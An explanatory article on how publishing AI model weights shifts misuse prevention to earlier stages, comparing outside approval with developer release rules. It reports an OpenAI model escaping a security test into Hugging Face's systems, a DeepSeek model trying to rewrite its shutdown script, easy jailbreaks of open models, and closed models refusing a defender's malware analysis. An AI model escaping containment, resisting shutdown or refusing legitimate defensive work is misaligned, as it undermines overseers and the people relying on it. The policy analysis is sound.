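# How publishing an AI model's weights moves misuse prevention to earlier stages

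## What developers can no longer do once weights are public

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and other people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Many of the protections that AI companies rely on to prevent misuse, such as someone using a model to break into computer networks or work towards a biological weapon, run on the companies' own servers, outside the model. A downloaded copy runs without those protections. A developer that intends to publish weights therefore has to do its prevention before release, and the rest of society has to deal with whatever the developer misses.

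### What a download contains

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. When someone sends K3 a question, a computer cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, turns these into numbers and runs them through 93 layers of arithmetic in which the weights are the fixed quantities. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. According to Moonshot's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only about 104 billion weights take part in each step, because K3 sends each token to just 16 of 896 blocks of weights. K3's knowledge of languages, programming and virology is stored in these weights as numbers, so the file has no passage about viruses that someone could delete.

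The whole K3 package takes up 1.56 terabytes and fits on one external hard drive. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of about four bits each, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Copying the file is much easier than running it, since a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to answer at a usable speed. 问舟 (2026) wrote in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the size of K3's successor, which has the same number of weights, all but rules out running it on a single machine with consumer graphics cards, even at four bits per weight. A company, a university or a criminal group with money can buy or rent enough hardware. Moonshot also made the job easier by publishing some of its own software for running the model and for running AI agents at scale, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

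People often loosely call such models "open source", though the developers usually don't release the training data and code. Moonshot's materials for K3 use the term "open weight".

### One request, two routes

In September 2026, the American developer Anthropic said its systems had blocked a request to its model Claude for help with a grant application. The application was for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the research aimed to make the virus progressively more harmful by changing how it spreads and evades the immune system.

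A hosted service can apply eight controls to a request like this. The person first needs an account, and the provider can ask who they are before giving them access to riskier functions. A filter, usually a smaller, separate program, then scores the incoming text and can block it. If the text gets through, the model may still refuse, because the developer trained it to decline such requests. If the model answers, another filter scores the outgoing text.

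Those four checks take seconds, while the remaining controls work over days or months. Staff and software monitor traffic across many conversations, which can expose a person who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. The provider can ban that person's account and patch the weakness they found, and every user gets the patched version at once. As a last resort, the provider can withdraw the model. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that this happened in June 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

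Controls on hosted models do not prevent all misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers nine months of cases in which attackers used Claude models for their work before the company intervened. But Anthropic writes that in each case it disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Attackers on a hosted service leave traces that the provider can use against later attackers.

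Suppose the same person downloads Kimi K3 instead and runs it on their own machines.

| Control | Does it survive on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|
| Account check | No. Anyone can download the files without dealing with Moonshot. |
| Input filter | No. The filter is a separate program on the provider's server. A developer can ship one with the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. |
| Refusal | Partly. The refusal training is in the weights, so it comes with the download, and the user can then train it away. |
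| Output filter | No, for the same reason as the input filter. |
| Monitoring | No. Prompts and answers stay on the user's machines. |
| Ban | No. The user has no account to close. |
| Patch | No. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. |
| Withdrawal | No. The developer can take down its own page, and existing copies go on working. |

Refusal is the only one of the eight safeguards that stays with a model once its weights are public, and it offers little protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two leading open-weight models through hacking exercises for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026. Safeguards barely got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, mostly when asked to take a program apart to see how it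 worked. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times, without retraining the model.

Legitimate users also benefit from the absence of these controls. A firm with confidential records may want a model whose prompts no outsider can log. Filters also interfere with harmless work. On one of Moonshot's in-house benchmarks, a set of 80 programming tasks that includes some on cybersecurity, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and hit a "fallback" on 13 others, which seems to mean that the service handed them to a weaker model.

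In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* reports that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate the break-in, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It ran the model on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). This is only one incident, but the controls that developers lose by publishing weights hindered a defender during a live attack.

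### The stages at which misuse can be prevented

The eight controls belong to a longer sequence that begins well before anyone types a request. The chikungunya case can serve again.

The earliest stage is choosing the training data. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses so that the model never learns much about the subject. This is usually called data filtering, though AISI calls it training data curation. The second stage is training, when the developer can teach the model to refuse, or try to make the refusals hold up against later tampering. The third stage is release, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights at all, to whom, in what order and after which tests. For open weights, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) calls for a test in which auditors get full access and retrain the model for harmful purposes, as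 an attacker could. The fourth stage is hosted use, where every control in the table except refusal operates.

The last stage of misuse prevention lies outside the AI industry. The chikungunya application would still have needed approval from reviewers at a funding body and then from a laboratory's safety committee. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. Similarly, organisations can fix security holes in their software before attackers find them.

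Once weights are public, developers can no longer use the hosted-use stage to prevent misuse by anyone who runs their own copy. They can still use the data, training and release stages, because these come before publication. The results of the data and training work are in the weights, and the release decision determines whether the weights become public. Society's defences also remain available because they do not depend on the model. For example, a funding body can reject a dangerous proposal whichever model helped to write it.

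The biggest change is that developers can no longer correct a misjudged risk after release, as they could if they hosted the model themselves. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI describes the resulting risk as "persistent and irreversible". This is presumably why, of the dozen or so techniques it reviewed, AISI singled out two pre-release ones, data curation and full-access audits, as among the most important, though it presents these ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

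A developer can regain some control by staging the release, widening access in steps and watching how people use the model at each one. Moonshot did something like this with K3. The model was available only through the company's own platform from 16 July, and the weights followed 11 days later. In the autumn, Moonshot published the weights of the successor, K3.1 Pro, 12 days after launch. Both times, though, it had promised the weights in advance, which would have made it harder to withhold them if a problem had emerged before publication.

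### The weak controls that remain

Some controls remain after a model is published. Its developer can attach licence terms, download sites can remove the files, and cloud companies that run the model for paying customers can set their own rules. K3 shows how much each of these controls can do.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model. Nearly all its conditions are commercial. A company that hosts the model and gives customers direct access to it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both rules. Only one sentence addresses misuse, and it requires users to comply with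 applicable laws. The licence has no list of forbidden uses like the one Meta attached to its Llama models. Such a list would probably make little difference, because Moonshot cannot see what happens on other people's machines, and a person willing to break the law on biological weapons is unlikely to be deterred by a licence.

Removing a model from download sites can slow its spread, and AISI considers it worth doing for that reason, while noting that nobody can roll back a release. The difficulty is that models can spread quickly. K3 drew more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first half hour. Its licence also allows redistribution, so anyone may upload a second copy with the notice attached, and Moonshot would have little ground for asking a site to delete it. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites the Chinese industry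 ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads for all the country's open models combined.

Cloud hosts look more promising, because K3 is so big that most people who want it will pay someone else to run it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 on release day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Like the developer of a closed model, a host can check accounts, filter requests, keep logs and ban people.

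The K3 licence gives Moonshot some influence over these companies. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that the $20 million threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform crosses it and must sign a contract. Moonshot could add safety rules to those contracts, though the published terms are about money and branding.

Users choose the host, so an attacker needs only one careless company, however strict the others are. An attacker with a budget can also rent hardware and load the weights without using a model host at all. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a "dark economy" of illicit hosts to grow up around open-weight models, like the existing trade in malware and stolen passwords. This is an opinionated forecast, but the incentives he describes are real. Price is unlikely to deter attackers either. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one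 long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have faced this choice since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in steps and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

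K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many weights as GPT-2, and by late 2026 it was no longer the newest model of its kind. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, the October survey by Brand and Lambert (2026), led with V4.1 Flash. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 5 November, placed first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, closed models held the top eight places on another leaderboard in October, and open models were a few months behind. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking skills.

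Developers of open models have begun to treat publication as something they must justify. In December, DeepSeek set out conditions for releasing its most capable weights (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A company that hosts its model makes thousands of small decisions about its users and can reverse most of them, whereas publishing the weights is one large decision, made before the company has met any of those users and on behalf of people in every country who had no say in it. Should the company make that decision, or should some authority above it? And would that authority need power only over the few firms able to train these models, or also over the hosts and everyone who already has a copy?

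## The case for outside approval before dangerous weights are published

Some researchers, and the head of one of the largest AI companies, think that a developer with a dangerous enough model should need someone else's approval before publishing its weights. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), arguing that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first, and that governments should enforce safety measures, for example through licences, when the stakes were high enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compared the most capable AI systems to fissile material and chemical weapons, which states try to keep from terrorists. Their nonproliferation policy is mostly about stolen weights and smuggled chips, but protecting weights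 from theft makes little sense if the owner is free to publish them.

People who hold this view often like open models. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest argument for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, also said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that publishing weights shares power and that his own group uses open-weight models for safety research. But he added that once such models have dangerous abilities, it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio also called in April 2026 for international institutions to deal with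 models like Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos is closed, so that appeal was about dangerous AI in general.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the US government should have the power to block a model that outside testers find too dangerous. He did not discuss open weights until July, after the release of Kimi K3 had led to talk of banning Chinese models. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also wrote that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Outside approval of open weights follows only from the two texts together, since the July statement would require testing for open models and the June essay would let the government block a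 model that fails.

### Why the developer should not decide alone

A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but publication cannot be undone. Users value this permanence because, as AISI notes, an open model gives them a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. It also means that a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release.

A mistaken release would mostly harm people with no connection to the developer, such as patients in a hospital whose computers have stopped working or anyone who catches an engineered virus. The developer, meanwhile, gains users and reputation, and may have a commercial strategy that depends on publishing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions one such strategy, in which a company gives a model away to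 encourage adoption or to raise demand for its other products.

The case for outside approval doesn't depend on developers being careless. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in 2025, to do more safety work. It also ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which its staff trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made this judgement under its internal framework and without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Both companies may have checked carefully, but outsiders could not tell.

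Developers also judge similar models differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, the updated version of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for determining whether it was.

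GLM-5.3 is a more recent case, and a more awkward one for developers, because its maker, the Chinese company Z.ai, had publicly recognised the danger. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners got early access in controlled environments. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards, succeeding between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

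Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their study compares a downloadable model with a hosted one, so there is reason for caution about the contrast. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had separately assessed the model's hacking abilities on 17 September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Both assessments came too late to affect the August release, whereas an approval rule would require them before release.

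### When waiting pays

The case for waiting can be put as a small calculation. Suppose a model would bring the world a benefit B for every month that people have its weights. An approver holds it back for T months to find out whether it would also make some great harm possible. The delay costs BT whatever the answer turns out to be. If the harm is real, which has probability q, the approver refuses the release and the world avoids a loss of H. Waiting therefore pays when

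qH > BT.

Suppose a model would provide 1 unit of benefit a month, and publishing it without a 6-month delay might cause 200 units of harm, equal to nearly 17 years of its benefits. If the chance that the harm is real is 5%, waiting prevents 10 units of harm on average and loses 6 units of benefit, so the approver should wait. At 2%, waiting prevents only 4 units of harm for the same loss of benefit, so the approver should allow publication. The break-even point is 3%.

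The formula relies on several assumptions. H has to be the harm minus the good the model would have done after the delay, because a refusal loses that good as well. Both sides need a common unit, which is hard to find when one side is cheaper software and the other is deaths. The formula also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, because then the wait would protect no one. Finally, tests during the delay have to detect the real dangers. If they catch only half of them, the expected harm avoided at 5% falls from 10 units to 5, which is less than the loss from waiting. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than 60% of real dangers.

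The last assumption is a problem for the two-week delay of GLM-5.3. Waiting half a month loses only 0.5 units, so on these numbers the delay would be worthwhile even for a 0.25% chance of learning about a real harm. But a delay can save the full H only if a bad result can stop the release. Z.ai had announced the length of the delay at the start, and a company that has named a date will find it embarrassing to stop. The two weeks could still have produced better safeguards, though later tests suggest that the safeguards were easy to get past.

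The formula also leaves out that waiting can reduce the harm itself. Anthropic restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. A later open-weight model could not be used to exploit the flaws they repaired.

The numerical case for waiting is clearest in biology. Amodei's July statement raises the possibility that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* similarly concludes that publishing models above a certain level of biological skill would cause a high expected number of deaths under present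 defences. These are forecasts, and nobody has measured q for such a model, but when H runs to millions of lives, even a small q is enough to favour waiting.

The same arithmetic shows why a developer might decide differently from everyone else. Suppose the company receives a fifth of the monthly benefit and would bear 1% of the harm. With q at 5%, waiting spares it 0.1 units of harm on average but loses it 1.2 units of benefit, so it publishes, although the world as a whole would do better to wait. These shares are invented, and the result depends on them. If the company received 1% of the benefit and bore 1% of the harm, it would make the same decision as an impartial approver. An advocate of outside approval therefore has to show that developers receive a larger share of the gains than of the losses. This is plausible for catastrophic harms, since a company can lose no more than it owns.

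### What an approver would do

Amodei's June essay contains the most detailed proposal for a decision by an outside body. He models it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

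The FAA can ground a plane that turns out to be unsafe, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Amodei wants the authority to be able to have a release "blocked or reversed", and for open models only blocking is possible. An approver would therefore have to get the decision right the first time, which is a reason to require harder tests than a hosted model needs.

Those tests would also have to disregard the model's refusals, because people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards score. CAISI made this point about GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, after measuring how well its safeguards resisted cleverly worded prompts. An approver would need the kind of full-access audit that AISI recommends.

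The computing threshold is another weak point. Amodei's July statement describes how companies use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) to get better models than their chips would normally allow. A distilled model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous. A threshold based on measured abilities would catch it, but somebody would first have to test models that seem harmless.

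*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access in place of a yes-or-no decision. Most models would stay open to everyone. A frontier model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could run experiments without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods. A developer could support its application with a safety case, a document that makes precise claims about the model's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for each.

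The sandbox seems the better of the two restricted tiers, because weights that only approved researchers may download can still leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. A leak of medical records is serious too, but a leaked model cannot be recalled, and every copy works as well as the original. If several hundred laboratories hold the full weights of a model too dangerous for the public, keeping it contained depends on the least careful of them.

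Özcan and colleagues are less definite about who makes the final decision. They call for enforceable standards, but expect voluntary efforts to develop gradually into binding law. During the voluntary period, the developer would still decide, with better guidance.

An approver outside China would also miss most of the leading open-weight developers, which are Chinese. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

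### Would approval become a permanent ban?

Critics fear that an approver would never say yes. Officials get the blame for an attack that follows a release they allowed, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they refuse one. Amodei's essay gives this worry some support. A few pages after proposing an FAA for AI, he complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years over a new medicine, partly because they assume that most candidates will fail. With the numbers used above, a seven-year delay would lose 84 units, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of real harm were above 42%.

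A legal deadline would deal with slow decisions. In the example, a 5% risk justifies waiting up to 10 months, so a law could require the approver to decide within six months, for example, and to publish its evidence if it refuses. Wrongful refusals are harder to deal with. If the approver permanently refused one harmless model in ten, and each would have brought another five years of benefits, those mistakes would lose 5.7 units on average, more than the 4 units gained by waiting. The approver would therefore have to reopen its refusals, for instance when laboratories start screening orders for synthetic DNA more strictly or when software companies have fixed the flaws that a model could exploit.

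The critics are right about some models, and advocates admit this. Özcan and colleagues accept that future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. The approval system is meant to refuse a model permanently if the danger is real and no defence exists.

How many models would end up in that group depends on whether developers can train a capable model without the dangerous abilities. If they can, many open models could pass. If they can't, and anyone can strip the safeguards from any set of weights, every open model with a dangerous ability will fail an honest test, and approval will amount to a ban on capable open models. Amodei says testing should settle this, and he points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

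### Who would control the approver?

Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if a regulator kept free rivals off the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected accusations that the company was trying to protect its business this way. In November he renewed his call for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists testing and auditing among its five principles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

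Incumbents are on both sides of the dispute, however. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google sell closed models too, and Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on. Anthropic could press an approver to be strict, but companies like these could also press it to be lenient.

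Amodei proposes limiting the blocking power to his four risks and adding protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he does not specify those protections in his essay. The July statement adds that open and closed models should face the same tests and that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt.

Identical tests would still favour closed models. A hosted model can pass because of its provider's safeguards, which an open model with the same abilities lacks. This real difference in risk may justify the unequal result, but companies selling closed models would also want that result. Outsiders could tell whether risk or commercial interest explained it only if the people who set the thresholds had no stake in the outcome and the approver published enough of its evidence for others to check. In biology, the approver could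 not publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a virus would itself be dangerous. It would have to show that evidence to independent scientists with security clearance, and rival developers would have to trust those scientists' conclusions.

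## The case for letting developers decide under published release rules

Some open-weight developers would rather make release decisions themselves and tell the public in advance how they will decide. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on cyberattacks and other large-scale risks on 3 December 2026. The American company Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, had described a looser approach that July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Both companies want to keep publishing weights but accept that a model can be too dangerous to publish.

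### Why a developer might judge best

A developer can test a model during training and has more ways to respond to bad results than an approver, who sees a finished model and can only say yes or no. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can, for example, pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities. A company that finds a problem early may be able to fix it with little effort, whereas an applicant facing a regulator has a reason to argue that there is no problem.

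A company's own rules also apply where a foreign regulator cannot reach, and official alternatives are still limited. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not seem to cover open models so far.

Open weights also make a developer's claims easier to check. Outsiders can download the model and repeat the company's tests on the same file, whereas they can study a hosted model only through a service that the company can change at any time. If DeepSeek claimed that a new model was worse at hacking than the best existing open model, a university could check the claim within weeks. The result would come too late to stop the release, but exposing a false claim would make the company's next one harder to believe.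 This accountability depends on published rules, because outsiders can't show that a company broke rules they haven't seen.

Finally, if each developer decides for itself, there is no single office approving every model that a government or an industry lobby could capture. One company's excessive caution also would not stop other developers from publishing their models.

### What DeepSeek requires

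DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. Each needs its own approval, so a model approved for hosted use does not automatically qualify for release as downloadable weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

Before a release, DeepSeek's evaluators test the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it copies itself, deceives them or resists changes to its goals. In each area, the evaluators ask in order what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

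*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to, and the question about inclination rests on this distinction. It offers less reassurance about published weights, since users can retrain them.

The answer to the third question can also differ between the two channels, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore tests every model it may publish with those filters switched off.

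An evaluation in November showed how much provider-side safeguards can affect a model's behaviour. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess a version of V4-Pro. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with those safeguards and 40% of the time without them. Judging the weights by the hosted result would have understated the rate by more than two thirds.

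DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed-weight models.

| Tier | Level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment, including tests without provider-side safeguards |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed-weight models | The same tests, plus a red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
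| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed-weight models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must document internally |

A red line is a level of risk that the company will not accept, and the margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after safeguards. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's assessors must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and the marginal and cumulative contribution of the release. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after publication, which favours changes to the training data or the weights over anything that runs on a server.

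The tiers apply to each risk area separately, because a model with a mediocre average score might still be the best in the world at helping with a biological weapon. A model that is L1 in three areas and L3 in biology has to meet the L3 conditions before DeepSeek can publish it.

DeepSeek has also promised to explain its decisions in the model card, the document that accompanies each release. The card will list the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why the company chose to publish.

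### How the thresholds move

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability, the best closed-weight model scores 80, and DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60. That score puts the model in L2, so DeepSeek does a red-line analysis, adds safeguards and takes the case to its committee. The committee approves, and DeepSeek publishes the weights.

The best open-weight model now scores 60. A month later, a rival that has adopted the same rules finishes a model that scores 59. It is in L1 and none of the extra conditions apply to it, although it is nearly as capable as the model that needed a committee's approval and far more capable than anything people could download two months earlier.

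A developer can reply that the rules should work this way. Anyone who wants a model that scores 59 can already download one that scores 60, so holding back the rival's model would protect nobody. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. It is a good argument when the two models are interchangeable.

A model that scores 60 might need a rack of expensive servers, while one that scores 59 runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines considered such differences when it decided to publish Inkling. Its tests suggested that the model would add little to the risk from existing open models, but the company regarded such a finding as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. DeepSeek's assessors might notice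 such factors when they record a model's contribution to risk, but an L1 model does not have to go before the committee.

Measurement error makes the boundary even less reliable. Suppose a model's true ability is 61, the threshold is 60, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model will score below 60 about 31% of the time and land in the lower tier by chance. Developers can also influence the result without cheating, because drawing out everything a model can do takes skill and computing time. A company that makes less effort will get a lower score and face fewer conditions.

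The least careful developer has the most influence over the L1 boundary. If a company with no release rules publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek can classify its next model as L1 if it scores 74. The upper boundary moves in a similar way. A model that scores 82 is in L3 while the closed frontier is at 80, but it drops to L2, unchanged, if a closed developer launches a model that scores 95. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis, but the explicit requirement for a documented margin would no longer apply.

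A fixed threshold would prevent this drift. DeepSeek could require a red-line analysis for every model above 55, whatever other companies had published. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead. That has some advantages, since AI models quickly outgrow tests and a threshold set this year might be of little use next year. But outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has relaxed its standards.

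### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines considers two things instead of using tiers: whether the model is safe, and whether the "ecosystem" (the people and organisations that would have to cope with misuse) is ready for it. The answers can change at different times, since software companies may fix the flaws a model could exploit while the model stays the same.

Under staged release, the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and use what it learns to decide on the next one. A cautious sequence might begin with selected security researchers, who could look for flaws before anyone else had the model. Paying customers might then get access through an API that the company monitors. Next, the company could offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. The last step would be to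 publish the weights.

Every step except the last is reversible, and this order also gives outsiders time to test the model. While Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's platform, the British and American testing institutes completed *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and found that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models with strong hacking abilities. Moonshot still decided whether to release the weights, but the public had some independent evidence about one of the main risks before the release became irreversible.

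However, the way people use a hosted service is an imperfect guide to how they will use published weights. Customers of a hosted service know that the company can see their prompts, and they can't switch off its filters. The attackers who worry the company most have good reason to wait for the weights. If monitoring finds little misuse, that may only be because monitoring deters it, so a company also needs worst-case fine-tuning tests.

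People also disagree about how long the stages should last. Thinking Machines wants them to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant when stronger models arrive. But Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, told TechCrunch that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. According to its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot planned to release the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later, and a hospital would struggle to test and install its software updates in that time. A short stage may be enough to find problems in the model, but it does little to prepare the people the model could harm.

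A developer is also poorly placed to judge when those people are ready. It knows its own model well, but it can't see how many hospitals have updated their systems or which DNA companies screen their orders, so it has no advantage over a public authority on this question. Thinking Machines plans to work with outside safety researchers, who could supply some of this information.

### A committee of employees

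DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that they may invite outside experts when necessary. The people who approve a risky release therefore work for the company proposing it, and some belong to teams that may have spent months preparing it.

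DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest by requiring the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of the teams that manage its release. This should help evaluators report bad results, but both groups still have the same employer. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep safety promises they make to themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The problem is most serious in L3, where the public may learn the least even though the risk is highest. Publication depends on a safety margin that DeepSeek documents internally, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders could repeat its hacking tests on the weights, but without the analysis they could not tell why the committee judged the risk acceptable given the scores.

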